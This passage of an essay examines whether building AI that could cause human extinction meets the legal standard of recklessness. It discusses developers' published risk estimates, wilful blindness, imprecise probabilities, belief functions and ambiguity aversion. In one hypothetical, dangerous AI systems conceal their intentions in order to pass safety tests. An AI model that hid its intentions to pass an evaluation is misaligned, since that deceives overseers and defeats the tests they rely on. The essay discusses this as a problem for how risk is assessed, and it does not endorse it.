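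This division is better suited to AI. Suppose each of the five experts runs a laboratory, and the laboratories are identical, including their test records. If each expert's own credence determined the size of the risk, then with a threshold of 5%, the experts at 20% and 90% would be taking a substantial risk and those at 0.1% and 1% would not, although they are all doing the same thing. It makes more sense to say that the risk is the same in all five laboratories and that the experts differ in how aware of it they are.

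### What people at the laboratories have said

Developers' own estimates are still important evidence of awareness, and some are public. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he also wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, though he gave no probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post had over 110 million views within days.

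Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic figure, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

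Other figures often appear beside Hubinger's as if they measured the same thing. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, warns that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds It, collects several older statements. The differences are easier to see side by side:

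| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, in another interview | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | P(doom), not further defined | Not stated |
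| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |

Only Hubinger's and Legg's figures are explicitly about extinction, and Legg's period starts only when something like human-level AI arrives. Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive. If extinction made up a fifth of that 25%, his probability of extinction would be 5%, but he did not say what the share was. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote in September 2026 that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". His warning is conditional, has no probability attached, and is not quite about extinction.

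Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". This may be a good reason not to rely on the numbers when estimating the danger, but it gives people less of an excuse to disregard their own estimates. Similarly, a man who fires a gun at someone despite a hunch that it is loaded can't defend himself by saying that it was only a hunch.

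### Denial and half-formed awareness

A developer might admit to a 10% estimate but say that she doesn't consider 10% substantial. In his earlier essay on the Code, Simons thinks the law very likely requires a reckless person to realise how large the risk is, as well as to know the facts that make it substantial. But the person need not have the legal term in mind. A speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and says "I think I can probably avoid him, but anyway, it's worth the risk" is aware enough. So is the developer, because she knows the size of the risk and disputes only what to call it. Simons also thinks that believing the risk was justified should be no defence.

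Someone who sees a risk but sincerely believes it is tiny is a harder case, and courts have disagreed about it. In *People v. Strong*, a man claimed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without doing any harm. He killed his victim by putting three knives and a hatchet into his chest. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter, since he might have failed to perceive the risk. An Arizona court similarly found that a youth who rode a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park was not aware of the risk to the cars, because he thought he could do it without hitting anything. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter after a contest to see whether one person could open a knife before the other drew a loaded gun. The judges seem to have thought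 it irrelevant whether the defendant considered the danger minimal.

If the New York court was right, a developer who sincerely puts the probability of extinction at one in a million is at worst negligent. That may be the right way to judge her individually, but it has an awkward consequence for companies. Coxon claimed that OpenAI's employees had not fully recognised what advanced AI could do, whereas Anthropic's understood the stakes. If he is right, judging people by their own estimates makes Anthropic's staff more culpable than OpenAI's for the same work, because they understand the risk better.

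But not everyone who sounds confident is a sincere denier. Johnson, writing about defendants who were mistaken about a child's age, points out that someone can reasonably believe something while being aware of, say, a 40% chance that it is false. He develops the point in an earlier article, *Beyond Belief*. In June 2025 Musk said of AI, "Most likely it'll be good?", which is compatible with a 20% chance of disaster. A developer's sincere statement that she expects things to go well therefore doesn't settle whether she is aware of a risk. To find that out, one has to ask how likely she thinks it is that she is wrong.

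Conversely, people may give a high number without quite believing it. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that some AI executives accept the arguments for danger in the abstract but have never really imagined everyone dying. An executive might give an interviewer an estimate of 10% and then not think about it when she approves a new system.

On Alexander and Ferzan's view, a person can be aware of a risk without thinking about its details at the time. They would treat a driver who runs a red light with a vague sense of danger as aware of the specific risks she would name if she thought for a moment. Simons objects that a driver who looks away from the road to change a CD could name those risks too, yet seems merely careless. He also doubts that there is always a fact about what lay behind a vague feeling. But executives who have published an estimate have already thought about the risk and named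 it, so they can't easily claim they were unaware of it.

### Avoiding the evidence, and disagreement within a company

Some people remain unaware of a danger because they avoid finding out. The doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court treat a person who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as though she had known it. Under the Code, awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it doesn't exist. Simons criticises this wording because it doesn't mention why the person failed to find out.

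Simons thinks a person's reason for not checking matters a great deal. Alexander and Ferzan describe a drug courier who knows there is a 1% chance that his suitcase contains drugs and could easily check. They think it is absurd to say he knows the drugs are there. Simons replies that the courier is roughly as culpable as one who is 90% sure if he doesn't look because he wants to stay in the gang and keep his profits, but not if he carries the suitcase out of friendship for somebody he admires.

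A developer may be tempted to keep her estimate low by avoiding tests. Suppose she puts the risk at 3%, and thinks a month of testing has a one in ten chance of raising her estimate to 21% and a nine in ten chance of lowering it to 1%. (The weighted average is still 3%.) If the threshold is 5%, she stays below it by not testing. A court that looked only at her estimate would give her a reason not to test, so it would also have to consider her decision not to test and her motive for it. The same applies to outside testing. Outlook India reports that Anthropic had not given its latest model to security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute. That would resemble wilful blindness only if Anthropic did this to avoid learning what they might find.

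In a company, it may also be unclear whose estimate to use. Suppose the five invented experts are the senior staff of one firm, and the one who estimates 1% is the chief executive. If only her estimate counts, the firm can avoid being judged reckless by promoting optimists. Averaging the staff's estimates has a similar weakness. If the experts who estimate 20% and 90% resign in protest, the average falls from 23.2% to 2%, even though there is no new evidence that the risk is lower.

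Johnson's approach is more helpful here. If the 20% expert is head of safety and has explained her reasons to the chief executive, those reasons are among the circumstances the chief executive knows. Even if the chief executive disagrees with them, a court should still count them as evidence when it measures the risk. The head of safety's 20% does not become the company's figure, just as Hubinger's post did not commit Anthropic to 10%.

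### Total risk and added risk

Hubinger's figure also covers AI built by anyone. A company may accept that the total risk is above 10% and still say its own work makes little difference, because its rivals would carry on without it. Musk has said he joined the race after realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, are building powerful AI, and A's chief executive puts the total risk of extinction at 10%, with 4 percentage points coming from A's systems and 3 each from B's and C's. She expects that if A stopped, B and C would take over its customers and researchers, and the total would fall only to 9.5%. By her estimates, A therefore adds half a percentage point to the total risk, even though its own systems account for 4 points of it.

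The 4% best fits the Code, which is concerned with the risk that a person's conduct will have a certain result. Someone who shoots a man has killed him even if another gunman would have done so a moment later. Counting only the added risk gives strange results when several people do the same dangerous thing. Alexander and Ferzan imagine twenty people who each fire a rifle at a victim to join a gang, knowing that only one rifle is loaded. Each adds a 5% risk of death. If all twenty rifles were loaded and everyone were a good shot, the victim would die even without any one person's shot, so nobody would add any risk. Yet loading the other nineteen rifles wouldn't make the shooters less culpable.

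Similarly, if B and C would also each add half a point, the three companies' added risks total 1.5 points, and nobody is held responsible for the other 8.5. Each company's excuse is true only because the other two are relying on it too.

The argument about rivals is better treated as a justification. A's chief executive is taking a 4% risk because, she says, stopping would not make the world much safer. She might even claim that A makes it safer. Coxon says that people at Anthropic believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. If the total risk would be 12% without A, A's participation lowers it by 2 points, which would be a serious justification if true.

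But this result depends on a guess about what competitors would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A's withdrawal would lead the others to stop too, leaving a risk of 1%. The risk without A is then 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 1%, or 8.7%, and A's participation raises the total by 1.3 percentage points instead of lowering it by 2.

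## Using a range of probabilities instead of one number

Company A's chief executive doesn't know how likely her rivals would be to stop if she did. Suppose her advisers put the chance between 5% and 40%. At 5%, the total risk without A would be 11.45%, so A's participation lowers it by about 1.5 points. At 40%, the total would be 7.6%, so A's participation raises it by 2.4 points. She could settle on 30% and get a definite answer, but it would reflect her choice of number rather than anything she knows about her rivals. Some philosophers and statisticians think that a person with so little evidence should keep the whole range.

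Elga (2010) rejects using a range of probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of the idea's appeal. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend 18%, 54% or 91% over the others as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't single out a number.

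The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes how much evidence there is from which way it points. Suppose you have tossed one coin a hundred times and got heads about half the time. You have never tossed a second coin, which may be biased in either direction. If you had to give a single probability of heads for each, you would probably say 50% for both, although you have much evidence for only one of those figures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), you could instead use 50% for the tested coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the other. Joyce calls such ranges, known as imprecise credences, "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The statistician Peter Walley similarly considers a lack of information the most important reason for them.

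Someone who prefers single numbers can reply, as with the two shipowners, that new evidence would change one opinion far more than the other. But that doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin, since a single bet on either coin has the same average value.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies this kind of reasoning to people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone. He argues that they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that their intuitive comparisons don't account for unknown factors precisely enough. He concludes that they should suspend judgment about which strategy is better overall. They can't just assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because vague reasons on both sides give no grounds for thinking that the effects balance exactly.

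His argument resembles Grossi's doubts about assigning a probability to ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. But his conclusion is broader than a test of substantial risk needs. Whether a strategy is better overall depends on all its consequences, while the probability of extinction concerns one outcome. Unknown possibilities widen the range of probabilities for that outcome, but not necessarily to the full 0 to 100%.

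### Upper and lower probabilities

Formally, one replaces a single probability function with a set of them, $\mathcal{P}$. Each function *p* in the set gives a definite probability to extinction, *D*. The lower and upper probabilities are the limits of those values:

$$\underline{P}(D) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(D), \qquad \overline{P}(D) = \sup_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(D)$$

When the set is finite, the lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values in it. The set is like a committee whose members each have precise opinions. For the five invented experts, the lower probability of extinction is 0.1% and the upper is 90%, so the probability that humanity avoids extinction from AI ranges from 10% to 99.9%.

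A range can also arise when nobody disagrees. Suppose a laboratory has two safeguards, and good records show that one fails 10% of the time and the other 5%. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that both fail, but only if the failures are independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be as low as zero, because one safeguard might always work when the other fails, or as high as 5%, because the weaker one might always fail when the stronger one does. The chance that both fail could therefore be above or below a threshold of 1%.

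Keeping the set of probabilities also preserves agreements that averaging destroys. Suppose two engineers agree that two alarms fail independently, but one thinks each alarm has a one in three chance of failing and the other thinks two in three. They put the chance of both failing at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. But their average for each alarm is 50%, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 25%. Averaging therefore implies that the failures are linked, which neither engineer believes.

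To apply a range to a threshold *t*, one needs a rule with three possible verdicts:

- The risk is substantial if the lower probability is above *t*.
- It is not substantial if the upper probability is below *t*.
- Otherwise the verdict is indeterminate.

The panel's range is 0.1% to 90%, so its verdict is indeterminate at a threshold of 1%, or at any other threshold between those limits. Pooling the estimates gave 23.2% or 6.1%, both above 1%, so someone who pools them would instead judge the risk substantial.

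A verdict is indeterminate when the risk is substantial on some estimates in the set but not on others, so it doesn't show that the risk is insubstantial. A regulator could then demand more tests, but a criminal court would probably have to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove its case. To get from the range to a decision, decision-makers need a further rule, such as giving extra weight to the worse end of the range.

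### Who decides what enters the set

Only the lowest and highest estimates determine the range, so the experts at 1%, 5% and 20% could change their minds considerably without altering it. At a threshold of 1%, a developer can block a finding of substantial risk with just one expert at 0.1%, and a campaigner can block the opposite finding with just one at 90%. Removing the experts at 0.1% and 1% would leave a range of 5% to 90%, making the risk substantial.

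In work published online in 2019, the philosopher Jennifer Carr argues that imprecise credences face the same worries about arbitrariness that led people to adopt them. Someone who can't explain why the probability should be 5% instead of 6% will also find it hard to explain why the lower limit should be 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

Joyce would say that the set should contain every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, regardless of who believes it. That is a better principle than asking five people and taking their highest and lowest estimates. But the evidence about AI excludes very little, so applying the principle strictly might leave every probability from 0 to 100%. Someone who starts from that range can never narrow it, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

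Suppose researchers make ten discoveries, each of which halves the odds of extinction. The 90% expert's odds fall from 9 to about 0.009, and her probability falls to 0.87%. Everyone on the panel is now below 1%, so the risk is no longer substantial at that threshold. But an expert who was certain of extinction would still be certain after any number of such discoveries, so if the panel includes one, the upper probability stays at 100%.

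The philosopher Susanna Rinard's preferred solution is to deny that anyone is ever justified in starting from the full range of probabilities. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. For AI, excluding complete certainty in either direction is easy to justify because nobody has the evidence for such certainty.

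Someone still has to decide whether 0.1% and 90% are compatible with the evidence. The developer shouldn't make that decision, because it has an interest in keeping at least one low estimate. In many courts, a judge decides whether an expert's methods are sound enough for a jury to hear the testimony. A similar gatekeeper could ask each AI expert to set out a model and say which observations would change the estimate. The gatekeeper should exclude experts for bad reasoning but not for extreme answers alone, since excluding the extremes would in effect decide whether the risk is substantial.

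### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that ranges fail because they don't tell people how to act. In his example, someone knows in advance that she will get the chance to make two bets, one immediately after the other, on the same claim *H*, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | *H* is true | *H* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

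She cares only about money, and she will learn nothing about the weather between the bets. Elga argues that it would be irrational for her to refuse both, since taking both makes 5 dollars for certain. Anyone with a single probability *p* for rain would not refuse both, because at least one of the bets always gains money on average. Bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, which is positive if *p* is below 60%, and Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive if *p* is above 40%.

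Now suppose her probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth between −5 and 12.50 dollars, and Bet B between −7.50 and 10, so the range doesn't settle whether either bet is good. If she may therefore take or leave each one, as seems natural, she may refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her 5 dollars.

Elga considers several ways she could prevent this. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if it rains would then be worth exactly 45 dollars to her, and it would be odd for someone who objects to a precise probability to insist on a precise price. Refusing Bet A could instead narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she would accept Bet B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion about the weather without any evidence, and compares it to becoming more confident of rain because she put on a rain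 poncho. She could also refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B, but he sees no reason why someone who cares only about money should treat Bet B differently because of a bet she has already turned down.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* concludes that a perfectly rational person has only sharp probabilities, meaning single numbers rather than ranges. A 2026 forum post recommends the paper and dismisses DiGiovanni's argument because it depends on unsharp probabilities.

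In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his criticism of ranges does not apply to one rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest average value across the range is highest. A bettor who follows this rule foresees that if she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she will then accept Bet B, because both bets together guarantee 5 dollars while Bet A alone could be worth −5. She therefore accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defends ranges by pointing to a rule that forbids refusing both bets. But Elga notes that the lowest-average rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

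In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires over a series of choices. They think a reasonable rule may permit someone to refuse both bets. A more basic reply is that people who can't rank two careers may make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, but it doesn't follow that they secretly have a precise ranking.

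Elga's argument doesn't refute the three-verdict rule, because the rule classifies risks and doesn't prescribe bets. But the argument does show a danger in acting on a range. A developer could cite 0.1% when a court asks her to justify a training run, and 90% when she asks the government to restrain her competitors. If she had to use a single probability, she would give the court and the government the same figure.

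### When learning widens the range

Another objection is that learning something can widen a range, which statisticians call dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you know nothing about a claim *X*. A friend who knows whether it is true writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. She paints over the original markings and tosses the coin.

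Before you look, your probability for heads is 50%. The coin lands with "X" facing up, so it landed heads if *X* is true and tails if *X* is false. Your probability for heads must now match your probability for *X*, which is anything from 0 to 100%. Your probability for heads would also spread to this range if the coin landed with "not X" facing up.

This could happen with AI too. Suppose experts agree that there is a 5% chance that a new system is dangerous, and that a safe system passes a certain test half the time. Some of them think dangerous systems conceal their intentions and pass 90% of the time, while the rest think dangerous systems pass only 10% of the time. If the system passes, the first group raises its estimate to 8.7% and the second lowers its estimate to 1%. If it fails, the first group lowers its estimate to 1% and the second raises its estimate to 8.7%. With a threshold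 of 2%, the risk is substantial before the test and indeterminate afterwards, whatever the result. A developer could therefore escape a finding of substantial risk by running a test whose results experts interpret in opposite ways.

White also argues that if you know you will end up with the wider range whatever happens, you should adopt it now. The usual reply is that the range only summarizes the set. After a pass, the high estimate comes from the experts who expect concealment, and after a failure, from the others. Each expert has responded correctly to the evidence, and each expert's estimates still average 5% over the two possible results.

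Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine whether changing the updating rule or disallowing the sets that cause dilation would help. Giving up ranges might not solve the problem, since Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories. A person who gives concealment a probability of exactly 50% stays at 5% whether the system passes or fails, but only because she chose 50%.

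A regulator can guard against the problem by asking the experts, before the test, what they would conclude from each possible result. If they would draw opposite conclusions from the same result, it seems reasonable to keep the earlier verdict until someone designs a better test.

### Lohn's Belief and Plausibility

An expert who says "5%" may mean that the evidence points mostly towards safety, or that there is hardly any evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests separating these meanings with two quantities from the mathematics of evidence, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

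Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Only one side definitely has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. Two sides definitely don't have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. Getting a single probability requires an assumption about the unseen sides, which Belief and Plausibility don't need. If you assume that the sides you have seen are typical, the probability is 1/3, or 33%. If you assume that each unseen side has an even chance of having a star, it is 42%.

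He writes an opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (*C*), certainty of no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, with a star in place of the catastrophe, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I = 1 - N$$

Lohn next imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. The result of combining their opinions depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

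Suppose the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, so neither expert has any evidence of safety. If the experts have independent evidence, we can multiply their weights. The weight for both experts supporting catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The weight for only the 15% expert supporting it is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, and the weight for only the 20% expert supporting it is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. These add up to a Belief of 0.32. The remaining 0.68 is shared ignorance, and since there is no evidence against a catastrophe, its Plausibility is 1.

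Now suppose each expert commits the remaining weight to safety. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They contradict each other with weight 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, so the Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the Plausibility is also 0.042. Yager's rule instead counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

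With a threshold of 10%, the same two experts can produce all three verdicts if Belief takes the place of the lower probability and Plausibility that of the upper:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 | Substantial |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 | Not substantial |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 | Indeterminate |

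The combined figure of 4.2% is lower than either expert's because Dempster's rule treats 50% as neutral. An estimate of 15% therefore counts as evidence against extinction, and a second estimate below 50% lowers the result further. This makes little sense if people should start out thinking extinction unlikely. If both experts had started at 1% and moved up to 15% and 20% because of separate evidence, ordinary probability theory would combine their findings into 81%.

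An analyst can also discount experts she doesn't fully trust. If she considers both experts only 30% reliable and counts the rest as ignorance, the choice of rule hardly matters, because both rules give a Belief of about 8% and a Plausibility of nearly 60%. These rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. If the experts have read the same articles and interpreted them differently, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging, which gives a Belief of 5.2%.

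Lohn's approach can show what a disagreement is about. He shows that a group of sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% and a worried group who put it at 25% could both have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would differ only about how much evidence there is for safety and how much is unknown. He doesn't claim that the groups actually think this, because nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

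Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence give different and sometimes strange answers, which he considers an important shortcoming, and says that no rule is always the right one. In a well-known paradox, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion, and each gives a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn also warns that experts may judge the strength of evidence no better than they judge probabilities, and perhaps worse, since they have had less practice. His main aim is to help people think and communicate clearly about risk, and accuracy is secondary.

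### Belief or Plausibility

Lohn sets no threshold for a substantial risk and doesn't say which quantity should be compared with a threshold. The choice depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt. A test based on Belief favours the developer because it doesn't count what is unknown as danger, whereas a test based on Plausibility does, which favours the people at risk.

The case for using Plausibility is strongest when the harm is irreversible and the developer controls the research. For a new technology, direct evidence of catastrophe may not exist until it is too late to act on it. Under a Belief test, a company would also benefit from learning as little as possible, unless courts treated deliberate ignorance as wilful blindness. But almost anything new has a high Plausibility of disaster if nobody has studied it. The first person to mix two harmless-looking chemicals has no direct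 evidence that the mixture won't give off a deadly gas. If Plausibility were the test, nearly every experiment would count as a substantial risk, including simple chemistry experiments as well as AI research.

Belief therefore seems the better test for finding that a risk is substantial if the threshold is low, as *Hall* suggests it should be for extinction. With a 1% threshold, Lohn's two experts are above it in every row of the table, so their disagreement about what the remainder means no longer matters. Plausibility should be below the threshold before we find that a risk is *not* substantial, since a lack of evidence for danger doesn't show that something is safe.

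This only works if the experts report their evidence directly. Converting the illustrative panel's probabilities into Belief gives 92% if the rest of each expert's probability represents ignorance, but about 0.0001% under Dempster's rule if it represents certainty of safety. A court that had only the five percentages could not tell which figure to use.

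## Giving extra weight to the worse end of the range

People who would rather bet on a tested coin than on an untested one show ambiguity aversion, the economists' term for preferring known odds to unknown ones. If this preference is reasonable, someone who faces a range of probabilities for a catastrophe may act on the worse end without claiming that it is correct.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case for ambiguity aversion comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody tells you. You will draw one ball, and you choose first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4:

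| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose bet 1, which wins on 30 of the 90 balls, over bet 2, which could win on any number from 0 to 60. They also choose bet 4, which wins on 60 balls, over bet 3, which could win on any number from 30 to 90.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 implies that red is more likely than black, but preferring bet 4 to bet 3 implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more likely than red. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. According to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, the payoff for yellow should therefore not affect the choice, and anyone who chooses bet 1 should also choose bet 3.

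Ellsberg tried his examples on some leading decision theorists, and a few made choices that fitted Savage's theory. Howard Raiffa violated it and felt guilty. Others, including Savage himself, violated it and kept their choices after thinking them over. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that these violations were "deliberate and orderly", and that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's rules in such cases. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in a survey of later theories, call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world.

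### Three rules for acting on a range

Economists have proposed several rules that allow for Ellsberg's choices. Each starts from a set of probabilities $\mathcal{P}$ and uses $EU_p(a)$, the average value of option *a* if the probability is *p*.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* (1989) values each option at its lowest average across the set:

$$V(a) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU_p(a)$$

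Elga exempted this rule from his criticism of ranges. In the urn example, bet 1 is worth 33 dollars whatever the mixture, while bet 2 is worth nothing if there are no black balls. Bet 4 is always worth 67 dollars, but bet 3 could be worth as little as 33. Someone following maxmin would therefore choose bets 1 and 4.

Leonid Hurwicz had earlier suggested mixing the best and worst cases, with a weight α between 0 and 1 that measures optimism:

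$$V(a) = \alpha \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU_p(a) + (1-\alpha) \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} EU_p(a)$$

When α is 0, this rule is the same as maxmin. In his 1961 article, Ellsberg used a similar rule that combines the worst case with one's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more one trusts it.

The *smooth model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses the whole set. A person gives each probability *p* a weight μ(*p*) for how credible it is, and then applies a function φ that makes bad averages count for more than good ones:

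$$V(a) = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mu(p)\, \varphi\big(EU_p(a)\big)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. The more sharply φ bends downwards, the closer the results come to maxmin.

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that a developer gains 1 unit if a project goes well and loses 100 if it ends in catastrophe, while stopping is worth 0. (In reality the cost of not building AI is uncertain too.) At a probability *p*, proceeding is worth

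$$(1-p) - 100p = 1 - 101p$$

so it breaks even at 1/101, or about 1%. The evidence supports anything from 0.1% to 3%, with a best estimate of 0.5%. Proceeding is then worth 0.899 at the low end, 0.495 at the best estimate and −2.03 at the high end.

For the smooth model, suppose the developer gives a weight of 86.2% to the 0.1% figure and 13.8% to the 3% figure, which average to 0.5%, and uses φ(*x*) = −*e*^(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion. With *a* = 1, proceeding scores 0.862 × (−0.41) + 0.138 × (−7.61), or about −1.40, and stopping scores −1. Stopping is therefore better. The table converts the smooth scores back into ordinary units of gain and loss:

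| Rule | Value of proceeding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 0.5% | +0.50 | Proceed |
| Maxmin | −2.03 | Stop |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | −0.57 | Stop |
| Smooth, *a* = 0.5 | +0.14 | Proceed |
| Smooth, *a* = 1 | −0.34 | Stop |

Someone using Hurwicz's rule would proceed only if they put more than 69% of the weight on the best case, and someone using Ellsberg's 1961 rule would proceed only if they had more than 80% confidence in the best estimate.

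The rules give different answers here only because the range spans the break-even point and the best estimate falls below it. With the five invented experts, whose estimates run from 0.1% to 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both far above the 1% break-even point, so maximizing expected value also means stopping. The Hurwicz rule gives the same answer unless about 99% of the weight goes on the lowest estimate.

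### Whether caution changes the probability

In the developer's case, a cautious person who follows maxmin chooses as though the probability of catastrophe were 3%, but that doesn't mean she believes it is 3%. With the urn, she values bet 2 as though there were no black balls and bet 3 as though all 60 unknown balls were black, and she can't believe both. Her beliefs about the urn are the same for both bets, and her caution makes her use whichever end of the range is worse for the bet she is considering.

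The economist William Fellner, who reported a similar experiment with decks of cards in 1961, suggested that people slant their probabilities when the odds are unknown. Ellsberg thought a range of probabilities described their state of mind better. The smooth model separates belief from caution completely, since the developer's credence stays at 0.5% throughout and φ represents all her caution.

A prosecutor can't argue that this developer was aware of a 3% risk just because a careful developer would have acted as if the risk were 3%. She knew only that the evidence did not rule out 3%, but she can still have consciously disregarded that fact.

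The −2.03 also includes the benefit of the project, so it bears on whether the risk is justifiable. To decide whether the risk is substantial, we leave out the benefit and compare the range of 0.1% to 3% with a threshold. A threshold of 1% falls inside that range, so the verdict is indeterminate. Ambiguity aversion is one way to settle it. Someone who is as cautious as possible compares 3% with the threshold and calls the risk substantial.

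Applied strictly, that has the same drawback as a test based on Plausibility, because almost anything new and unstudied has an alarming worst case. A Hurwicz weight is less drastic. If the worse end gets 30% of the weight, a range of 0.1% to 3% counts as 0.97%, just below the threshold, while the invented panel's range counts as 27%. But nobody has a good argument for choosing 30% over 35%, which would put the first range above the threshold. A court that used such a weight would be setting policy on how cautious people must be, and it ought to say so instead of presenting 0.97% as an estimate of the danger.

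### Imposing unknown odds on other people

Most of the people Ellsberg asked avoided bets with unknown odds, but a minority deliberately chose them, and he considered the minority no less reasonable. If a person's attitude to unknown odds is a matter of taste, a developer who likes them makes no mistake by going ahead. A duty to be cautious would have to come from the fact that other people bear the risk.

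A mountaineer climbing alone can decide for herself whether to accept the unknown odds of using a new, untested rope. But if she is guiding ten clients tied to that rope, some of them might accept a known 0.5% chance of a fall but refuse a chance that could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Their refusal would be reasonable, and if she can't ask them, she shouldn't assume they are as willing as she is to accept unknown odds. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues similarly, for known odds, that someone who must choose for a person whose attitude to risk she doesn't know should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude.

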